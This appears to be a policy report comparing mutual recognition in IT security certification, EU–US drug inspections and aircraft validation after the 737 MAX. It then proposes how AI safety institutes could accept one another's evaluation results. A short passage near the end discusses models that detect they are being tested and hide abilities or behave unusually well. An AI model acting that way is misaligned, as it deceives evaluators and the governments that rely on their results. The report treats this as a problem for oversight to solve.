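The signals intelligence agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Canada took part in the Common Criteria (2000) arrangement. Such agencies may want to keep security flaws secret so they can use them for spying, but they still signed, mostly with allies. South Korea joined later.

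#### Issuing members and accepting members

The arrangement's "certificate authorising" members run certification bodies and issue certificates that the others accept, while its "certificate consuming" members only accept them. A country without laboratories can thus use other countries' certificates immediately, and apply to issue its own once it has the skill.

An applicant has to pass a "shadow certification", in which experts from existing members follow its certifiers through a real evaluation. Issuing members also agree to peer checks about every five years, though these are formally voluntary. The arrangement isn't legally binding, so a member whose certificates others refuse can complain but can't sue.

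#### The cap on recognition

The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Common Criteria India explains that a higher level means the laboratory has verified the product's security claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure.

Members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2, plus a check on how the developer fixes flaws. They can recognise higher levels for a product tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements that governments, laboratories and companies write together for one kind of product.

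Other members still recognise a certificate above the limit, but only up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's information security agency. If a German laboratory certifies an ordinary product at EAL5, South Korean officials can treat it as EAL2.

EAL4 is the first level at which the laboratory has to examine source code. When members lowered the general limit, they stopped automatically recognising the most in-depth evaluations, which also depend most on the laboratory's skill. Two competent teams will probably agree on whether a firewall blocks a listed type of traffic, but they may well disagree about whether its code contains a weakness.

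A smaller group of countries has extended recognition further. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* describes a separate European agreement, signed by 11 countries, that took effect in March 1998. Under a later version, members recognised certificates at higher levels for certain products, including smart cards, in which some European agencies and laboratories had specialised.

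#### The national-security exception and the complaints

A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would break its own laws, and in particular if the product will protect classified information. German officials could accept the French firewall for an ordinary office network but demand German tests before using it to guard military secrets. The exception lets members refuse certificates where a hidden flaw would do the most damage, but the intelligence agencies probably would not have signed without it.

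Companies complain mainly about cost and delay. The price of an evaluation rises with the assurance level, and developers have to prepare a lot of documentation before the laboratory can finish. The certificate applies to only one version of the product. If an evaluation takes 12 months and the company releases a new version every four months, the certified version will be three releases old when the certificate arrives. Mutual recognition means the company doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in every country, but it doesn't make the first evaluation faster.

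Some also doubt that the certificates deserve the trust members place in them. exl.pages.dev's *IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia-style article, reports the complaint that no permanently staffed body monitors compliance and that nobody controls how companies make a product after certification. Peer checks every five years can show that a certification body is competent, but they are unlikely to catch a company that quietly changes a component after certification.

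### The EU–US agreement on medicine factories

Drug inspectors visit factories to check that they are clean, that staff follow the approved process and that the company investigates bad batches. They call these requirements good manufacturing practice. American and European inspectors used to duplicate some of this work. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), both might inspect a factory in the same year, even if it had an excellent record.

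The two sides first agreed to rely on each other's inspections in 1998, but never fully implemented the deal, as EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) acknowledges. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.) The second attempt succeeded, slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | FDA staff begin observing European audits |
| March 2017 | The two sides finish signing a new agreement |
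| November 2017 | Recognition begins, with the FDA accepting the first group of national regulators |
| July 2019 | The FDA accepts the last EU country for human medicines |
| May 2023 | Recognition begins for animal medicines |
| October 2025 | EU regulators may start relying on FDA inspections in other parts of the world |
| May 2026 | The FDA completes its assessments for animal medicines |

Recognition for human medicines was complete 21 years after the first agreement and five years after the first observed audit. The working agreement still does not cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma.

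#### How each side judged the other

The EU had to assess one American agency, while the FDA had to assess the regulators of 28 countries. The FDA saved effort by using an existing European audit programme, in which officials from two countries examine the inspectorate of a third. FDA staff first watched British and Norwegian auditors examine Sweden's inspectorate, according to RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals.

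Each country then sent the FDA a file containing the audit report, four factory inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors who wrote them, a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of the country's factories. Two FDA teams reviewed the files, with 70 days for each one after translation. They considered whether each country's regulator had enough resources, trained inspectors and the legal power to act on what it found, but didn't require it to follow the FDA's procedures.

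The negotiators had also set the agreement to lapse on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not assessed every country by then, provided the countries had sent their files on time. The FDA accepted the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July.

A regulator that requests an existing inspection report from the other side should receive it within 30 days. It can also ask the other side to inspect a factory, and can send its own inspectors if the other side declines. Either side can reject a report that looks inconsistent or inadequate, but must explain why. Either can also suspend a regulator whose standards have fallen. Each national regulator must be audited every five or six years, and the FDA may observe the audit.

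#### Sharing trade secrets

An inspection report can reveal exactly how a company makes a drug. EMA told the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, that until 2017 the FDA removed trade secrets from its reports before sending them to Europe. European officials would have found it hard to rely on reports with those details missing.

The solution was a written commitment, which the FDA has published. In it, EMA and the European Commission's health department promised to use trade secrets from factory inspections only for regulation, and to resist requests for disclosure under the EU's transparency law. They also promised to warn the FDA if a court or parliament tried to obtain the information, unless the warning would harm the inquiry. The FDA's commissioner certified that both bodies had the legal authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets.

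An EU country's regulator could receive trade secrets only after making its own arrangement with the FDA. Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, reported that the FDA needed such an arrangement with each EU country.

These promises can't stop a European court from ordering disclosure, and the commitment creates no legal rights. The main sanction for breaking it is that the FDA could stop sharing reports. That is a serious threat to a regulator that depends on them, but carrying it out would do little for a company whose process had already leaked.

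#### Inspections saved

By December 2019, the FDA had postponed 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European regulators had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs. These figures come from *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), written by an FDA official. The agency reported a 25 percent reduction in its routine EU inspections that year, according to *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU*.

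More recent savings are harder to estimate because the FDA has published two very different counts for the year to September 2025. The *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* gives 392 recognised routine inspections, 368 of them under the EU heading. The *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives 61 partner inspections. The first count covers more products, including animal medicines, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The FDA itself carried out 546 foreign inspections of human-drug factories that year, so its partners' inspections equalled between 11 and 72 percent of that number, depending on the count.

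Some recognised inspections may not have replaced an FDA inspection, since the FDA might never have visited those factories. The agency also still inspects in Europe, although its 227 EU inspections that year included medical devices, which the agreement doesn't cover.

It is even less clear whether the agreement has made medicines safer. At the FDA's request, a committee of the US National Academies studied such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on how well they worked. Although regulators know how many inspections they skipped, they would struggle to work out how many defects their own inspectors would have caught.

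### Aircraft after the 737 MAX crashes

When Boeing designs an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then "validates" the approval, which means deciding how much of the FAA's work to recheck. For European designs, the roles reverse.

EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, said a safety agreement that took effect in May 2011 had led the agency to recheck less and less, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). In September 2017, the FAA and EASA signed new procedures for accepting more approvals without technical involvement, AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) reports. Both had approved the 737 MAX that March, under the previous procedures.

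#### How trust failed

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor and could do this repeatedly if the sensor failed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

EASA had examined the original design but concentrated on known difficulties, differences between American and European rules, and the features that Boeing and the FAA had highlighted as new. It looked closely at the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronic controls for the wing spoilers. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as new or critical. European engineers may well have been able to spot the danger, but they had little reason to look at MCAS.

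The FAA had also delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, so when EASA relied on the FAA, it was partly relying on Boeing.

#### What replaced it

EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then spent more than 20 months on its own review. Its pilots flew the aircraft and tested failures in a simulator, and its staff audited Boeing and the company that supplied the flight control computer.

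The review found problems beyond MCAS. Boeing had run some wires so close together that damage to one bundle could move the tail surface without a command from the pilots. In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also banned a type of precision approach because Boeing had not suitably tested what would happen if certain sensors failed. These findings are good evidence that a second evaluator can catch what the first one missed, at least when it chooses where to look.

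Even in this review, EASA based its assessment of one failure partly on other authorities' tests, because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

In January 2021 Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had "stopped this trend" of declining involvement. *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*, a story carried by Air Freight News, reported that the closer checks would also apply to aircraft from Canada and Brazil. Manufacturers in both countries thus faced more scrutiny because of a failure by the foreign authority that first certified the 737 MAX.

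Two members of the US Congress objected and asked the transportation secretary to confirm that the European plans didn't violate the safety agreement, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021). The head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, replied that his agency was closely monitoring EASA's approach. The dispute illustrates a risk of long-standing recognition. The other side may come to feel entitled to acceptance, so an authority that resumes checks for good reasons can look as if it is breaking a promise.

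The agreement stayed in place. EASA took back more of the decision about what to recheck, but it didn't replace recognition with a complete second certification of every American aircraft. A later joint roadmap from the FAA and EASA still aims to improve how each accepts the other's approvals, and adds cooperation beyond individual aircraft.

### When recognition lasts

The two medicines agreements offer the best comparison, because the same parties tried twice to recognise each other's inspections. In the successful attempt, the FDA observed European auditors before relying on their inspectorates, both sides faced a deadline, and they found a way to exchange complete reports. Other things had changed since 1998, so none of these fully explains the success. But observing real work has also been part of the Common Criteria arrangement, which has lasted more than 25 years.

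Besides familiarity between the authorities, mutual recognition seems to require that the accepting authority learns what is new about each product and can examine any part it chooses. Familiarity alone isn't sufficient. EASA and the FAA had worked together for years before the 737 MAX, and their familiarity probably made it easier to reduce the checks.

To use that right, it needs its own experts. EASA could ground and review the 737 MAX because it still employed engineers and test pilots. A country that accepts Common Criteria certificates but issues none can refuse one, but may be unable to say what is wrong with the product. If every member relied on the others in this way, none would have the experts to notice a mistake.

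Recognition has also lasted where the parties limited it to what they trusted each other to do. Common Criteria members lowered the cap on the assurance level they recognize and excluded classified uses. The EU and the United States started with ordinary human medicines and added animal medicines years later. These limits reduce the savings, but they let governments cooperate on the easier cases without first settling the hardest ones.

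Mutual recognition works better when one regulator's failure doesn't end the whole arrangement. If one EU country's drug inspectors become careless, the FDA can suspend recognition of that country's regulator and keep relying on the others. It would be much more reluctant to act if its only choice were to end the agreement with all of them.

Both sides also need to gain something. American and European drug regulators each have factories to inspect in the other's territory, so each can save the other inspection trips. A Common Criteria member that only accepts certificates saves effort but does no evaluations for the other members, so it has less bargaining power if they change the rules.

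Finally, a result has to stay useful long enough to be worth accepting. A medicine factory that passes inspection in May will probably be much the same in October, and regulators can send an alert if it isn't. A firewall may have changed twice by then, so a foreign government that accepts its certificate could be relying on a test of a version the company no longer sells.

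## What mutual recognition between AI safety institutes would require

National institutes have tested models together and written joint guidance, but none is required to accept another's results. Such a requirement would be harder to create for AI than it was for firewalls or medicine factories, because a frontier developer may release a new model every few weeks and two competent teams can get very different scores from the same model.

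### What the institutes do together now

The American and British institutes were the first to test frontier models jointly. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. Each government remained free to disregard the other's findings.

The International Network's testing exercises have involved more countries. Korea AISI has summarised the first two, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) is the report on the third.

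| Exercise | Models | Subject | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge | Testing in several languages is feasible, but institutes need to align their methods |
| Second | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful answers and cyber skills, in ten languages | Grading is partly subjective, translations are imperfect and automatic graders have limits |
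| Third, July 2025 | Two models as agents and two as judges | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers must check how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer |

The organisers of the third exercise aimed to improve methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercises are therefore more useful for explaining why results differ than for measuring by how much. Results may differ because a prompt becomes vaguer in translation, for example, or because one grader counts a half-hearted warning as a refusal and another doesn't. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the second exercise, includes common rules for translating and grading, and discusses nine languages separately. In the third exercise,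 human graders could consult the AI judges' evaluations, which may have made the two sets of grades more alike than they would have been if the humans had graded independently.

The ExploitBench scores described earlier better indicate the size of the gap. Japan AISI's and CAISI's results for GLM-5.3 were nine points apart, though the two organizations counted attempts differently.

The institutes also did different jobs in these exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and worked on the Kiswahili data, but there is no record of it running a model. A government deciding whose results to trust would learn a good deal from these exercises about Singapore's and Britain's testers, but much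 less about Kenya's.

In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests that use pre-written questions, mainly to measure what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, as well as human uplift studies and how to interpret results. These omissions include most of what governments are likely to disagree about.

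The guidance is detailed on the tests it does cover. It suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final run. Without this separation, an evaluator could keep adjusting its prompts until the model did well on the same questions used for the reported result. Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record the model version, the company running it, the exact test code and every relevant setting. With those records, a foreign institute could check much of a result without access to the model.

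The AI Security Institute says that agreeing on such practices should make evaluations easier to compare. It also says the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, but neither the agreement nor the guidance obliges anyone to accept an evaluation's result.

Japan and South Korea have only just begun working together at a technical level. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 30 people from the two countries' AI safety institutes attended their first joint workshop on 8 and 9 October. The Japanese institute described its project to build safety and security benchmarks for AI used in Japan. The Korean institute presented its work on attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. The institutes announced no agreement and no plan for a joint test.

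### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for the United States to lead an international effort on standards for frontier models. 김 described it in the Korean press as a plan for sharing evaluation results through the national institutes. Sharing results is different from accepting them, however, and each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", according to the text quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*.

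Much of the proposal concerns AI that helps build its successors. OpenAI wants common ways to measure how much of a company's research AI does by itself, to decide when a human must review it, and to classify incidents. The work would build on institutes in ten countries. Constantin's list includes Germany and India, which aren't members of the Network in their own right. It leaves out the EU's AI Office, the only body with a legal power to demand a model.

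OpenAI had come closer to mutual recognition in June, when its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* said a network of national institutions could establish shared methods and "recognize trusted evidence". The document also says what an evaluation report should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write detailed specifications for such assessments.

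OpenAI would benefit from mutual recognition, since one accepted test is less trouble than five. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that developers would resist giving institutes access in many different ways, or repeating evaluations that produce the same evidence. Avoiding duplicate evaluations is a good reason for recognition even if one distrusts OpenAI's motives, because the institutes are short of staff.

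Other countries have more reason to worry about the plan to run standard-setting through CAISI. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* also mentions sharing evaluations among democracies and like-minded nations, which presumably excludes China. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, told 김 that something doesn't become a standard because companies such as OpenAI call it one, and that writing a document is different from creating authority.

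### Legal openings

Developers sign the EU's Code of Practice, while foreign governments don't, so it can't oblige the AI Office to accept a British or Korean result. It does tell foreign evaluators what to aim for. According to NAAIMES, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

- Internal validity: the score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test.
- External validity: the result also holds in real-world conditions.
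- Reproducibility: another team could repeat the test and get a similar result.

A test in Seoul can have all three, so a developer could try to use one evaluation for both Korean officials and the AI Office without a treaty. The office could still find the evaluation inadequate.

Article 39 of the AI Act lets testing bodies in a foreign country carry out the Act's checks on certain high-risk AI systems if that country has an agreement with the EU. The article doesn't apply to evaluations of general-purpose models, but negotiators could copy its approach to create a stronger form of mutual recognition.

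The US state of Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, presents this and other state laws as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

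An Illinois audit could help foreign governments if the developer agreed to send them the report. If Illinois accepted an audit by a British firm, the reliance would be one-way, because the British government would have no obligation to Illinois. Illinois also can't promise that CAISI will accept anything from UK AISI.

### A possible arrangement

#### What each party accepts

Suppose an institute finds that a model solved 40 of 71 cyber tasks and concludes that the developer can safely release it. Another government might accept the raw result, that the model solved 40 tasks under the stated conditions. It might also accept the method, agreeing that those tasks measure cyber skill well. Or it might accept the conclusion that release is safe.

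An agreement should cover raw results and methods but not verdicts. The national institutes have not agreed on how to interpret results, and UK AISI has said that evaluations can't certify a model as safe. Drug regulators similarly agreed to rely on each other's factual findings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, also favours compatible safety evidence over automatic recognition of another country's approval.

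An institute that accepted another's raw result but not its method would save little work. British officials could agree that a model solved 40 tasks and still demand their own test because they thought the tasks were too easy.

The agreement should also treat successful and failed attacks differently, since an attack may fail only because the testers didn't try hard enough. A foreign government could accept a report of a successful attack immediately, but treat a failed attack as evidence only that the testers' level of effort was not enough, such as five attempts per task with 50 million tokens each.

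#### Who checks the institutes

Ordinary laboratories already have a system for mutual recognition. National accreditation bodies inspect them and check one another through two international organisations, ILAC and IAF. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, counts membership of these arrangements as part of a country's capacity for mutual recognition.

An accreditation body could check whether an institute keeps proper records and trains its staff, but it would struggle to tell how well the testers draw out a model's abilities. To judge that, institutes would have to watch one another work, as Common Criteria members do before they let a country issue certificates.

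The institutes could also test the same open-weight model once or twice a year and compare the results. This needn't be expensive, judging by the few hundred dollars Japan AISI spent running GLM-5.3, and it wouldn't expose any developer's secrets.

The institutes would need to decide how large a difference should cause concern, because some of it will be chance. Take the 71 cyber tasks and assume the most random case, in which the model has an even chance of solving each task on each attempt. The standard error of the difference between two institutes' scores, with *n* attempts per task, is:

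√(2 × 0.25 / (71 × *n*))

With one attempt per task, the difference between two equally good institutes' scores has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, so their scores would be within about 16 points of each other in 95 percent of comparisons. With five attempts per task, they would be within about 7. Scores on real tasks vary less, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never. If two institutes made five attempts per task and their scores still differed by 10 points, they should find out why.

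#### What stays confidential

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's contribution to the Network's discussions, says evaluators should share enough for people to understand, trust and use their results. A foreign institute that relies on a result needs much more than the public does:

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public, after release | The model version, the kinds of test and the main results |
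| Partner institutes | The settings, edited logs, known weaknesses and a list of what is new in the model |
| The testing institute only | Any weights it holds, classified questions, dangerous answers and working attacks |

The list of new features is there so that partners don't overlook something important, as European engineers did with the 737 MAX.

The testing institute would need the developer's permission to share any of this before release, so its contract should name the partners from the start. Partners should promise to warn the testing institute if a court or minister demands the material, as European drug regulators promised the FDA. Keeping attack code out of the shared logs would reduce the risk that an American developer needs an export licence for them.

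#### When a party may retest

A party should be able to run its own test if:

- the model or its safeguards have changed
- the logs contain a mistake
- somebody has found a better way to draw out the ability in question
- the original test didn't cover the party's own languages or software

Each party should also be able to retest a few models a year without giving a reason. Otherwise, an institute could learn what its partners look for in a report and get careless about the rest.

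These rights are worth little if the developer can refuse access, as it can in Britain. So before the first test, the developer should have to agree to let any partner run a limited retest. In return, it would avoid a full evaluation in each country. If it later refused, the partners would stop accepting results for that model.

Some tests would need an exception. Marta Ziosi and colleagues, who study AI governance, suggest that tests requiring deep access or security clearance may have to stay in the developer's jurisdiction. Partner institutes could send an observer to a white-box test if the developer agreed. For classified tests, they might receive only a short statement of the result, which is closer to information sharing than to recognition.

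### A Korean model tested in Seoul

Suppose a Korean company is a month from launching a closed model in Britain and the EU, and Britain has shared the 71 cyber tasks with Korea AISI. Korea AISI tests the model on them, and it solves 27, or 38 percent. Korea AISI then sends its report to UK AISI and the EU's AI Office.

The British testers accept the 27 successes, but Korea AISI stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens, and they know from their own work that some tasks need up to 50 million. They ask to rerun the 44 failed tasks at the higher limit, with five attempts at each. At Claude Opus 4.6 prices, the rerun costs at most $8,800, compared with $14,200 for all 71 tasks. The model solves five more, which raises its score to 45 percent, and Korea AISI corrects its report.

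The two foreign bodies might treat the rest of the report like this:

| Test in Seoul | London | Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | Accepts the successes and reruns the failures | Accepts the corrected result |
| Safeguards, tested in Korean | Accepts the result for Korean and tests English | Accepts the result for Korean and tests European languages |
| Questions about biological weapons | Uses its own questions, because Korea AISI has few specialists | Waits for the British result |
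| Inspection of the model's internals | Accepts what its observer saw | Treats the finding as information, because it sent no observer |

UK AISI doesn't approve models, so accepting the Korean report saves it staff time and lets it warn British hospitals or power companies sooner. The EU AI Office, however, has to enforce legal duties. It can use the report when deciding whether it knows enough about the model, but it should keep its power to run its own evaluation, though a good report makes it less likely to need that power.

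Neither British ministers nor the AI Office accepts a Korean verdict that the model is ready for release. The ministers might decide that a score of 45 percent justifies a warning to companies, while the AI Office might ask the developer for stronger safeguards.

Ten days before launch, the company retrains the model to refuse more requests. The safeguard results no longer apply, so all three institutes run a shorter version of their tests on the retrained model. The cyber results can still be used if the retrained model gets a similar score on a sample of the tasks.

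South Korea would expect something in return, and it most lacks early information about American models. UK AISI could provide that only if the American developer's contract allowed it and the US government didn't object. Britain can more easily offer its test questions and training for Korean evaluators. That may be enough while Korea AISI is still building up its own testing. At first, partners might rely on Korea AISI only for tests in Korean. 김 reports that in August the institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, told the British officials who coordinate the Network that South Korea would take an active part in joint evaluation if the other institutes joined too.

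### Objections

#### Governments have no agreed danger thresholds

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. If experts can't agree on which models need oversight, governments may find it even harder to agree on what counts as too much help with a biological weapon.

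AI safety institutes can share measurements without agreeing on which results call for action. For example, Britain could act when a model solves 30 tasks in a shared cyber test, and the EU when it solves 40. They would need to agree on which tasks to use, but that is a smaller problem than agreeing on when to act.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give a network of institutes authority to pause a model's development. Thresholds would matter more under this treaty because the institutes would have to share verdicts as well as results.

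#### Models change after testing

A recognition process that takes months for each model would be of little use, because the developer would often have released a newer one by the end. Governments can instead spend a year or two examining one another's institutes and methods in advance, and then accept individual results within days.

Small, unannounced changes are harder to deal with. NAAIMES warns that the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it, for instance if a provider has compressed the weights to save money. An institute that holds the weights can compute a fingerprint of them. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the institute has to rely on the developer to say which version it tested, unless an enclave can prove it.

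#### Results depend on the test setup

A few settings in Japan AISI's first run of GLM-5.3 made the model look far weaker than it was. If partners had accepted that result, several governments would have underestimated the model.

Detailed logs would help them notice such a mistake, as Japan AISI's own records did. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores or other published scores and investigate large differences. This works well for catching broken software but is a weaker check on the developer, because testers who keep adjusting their settings until they match the developer's score may reproduce its mistakes. Some duplicate testing is therefore worth paying for, even between institutes that trust each other.

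#### Models may behave differently when tested

A model that detects it is being tested may hide an ability or behave unusually well. NAAIMES recommends reporting any case in which a model mentions that it is being tested, but warns that a model may notice without saying so. This problem also affects domestic evaluations, but mutual recognition makes it worse because a model that deceives one institute also misleads every government that relies on that institute's result.

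Until there is a good technical answer, institutes should share evidence of dangerous behaviour but not rely on one another's failure to find any. They can also vary their setups in random retests, which would make it harder for a model to pass them all by recognising one familiar test.

#### A government can withdraw

The United States helped lead the Network's first joint test but is not among the nine participating members named in the reports on the second and third. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that American withdrawal from joint testing has made the Network's coordinating role increasingly nominal. In October 2025, however, Kim Myung-joo told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December, so the US government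 had not left the Network altogether. Britain became the Network's coordinator after that meeting, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

No agreement can stop a determined government from leaving, but the parties can limit the damage. They could require six months' notice and let everyone keep using results they have already received. Separate agreements between pairs of countries would also survive one country's departure better than a single agreement among ten. Each country would still need a few testers of its own.

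If the United States withdrew, it could still withhold access to closed American models despite these measures. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore could begin without the United States by recognising one another's tests of open-weight models. Any of them could check a doubtful result by downloading the same weights and rerunning the test.
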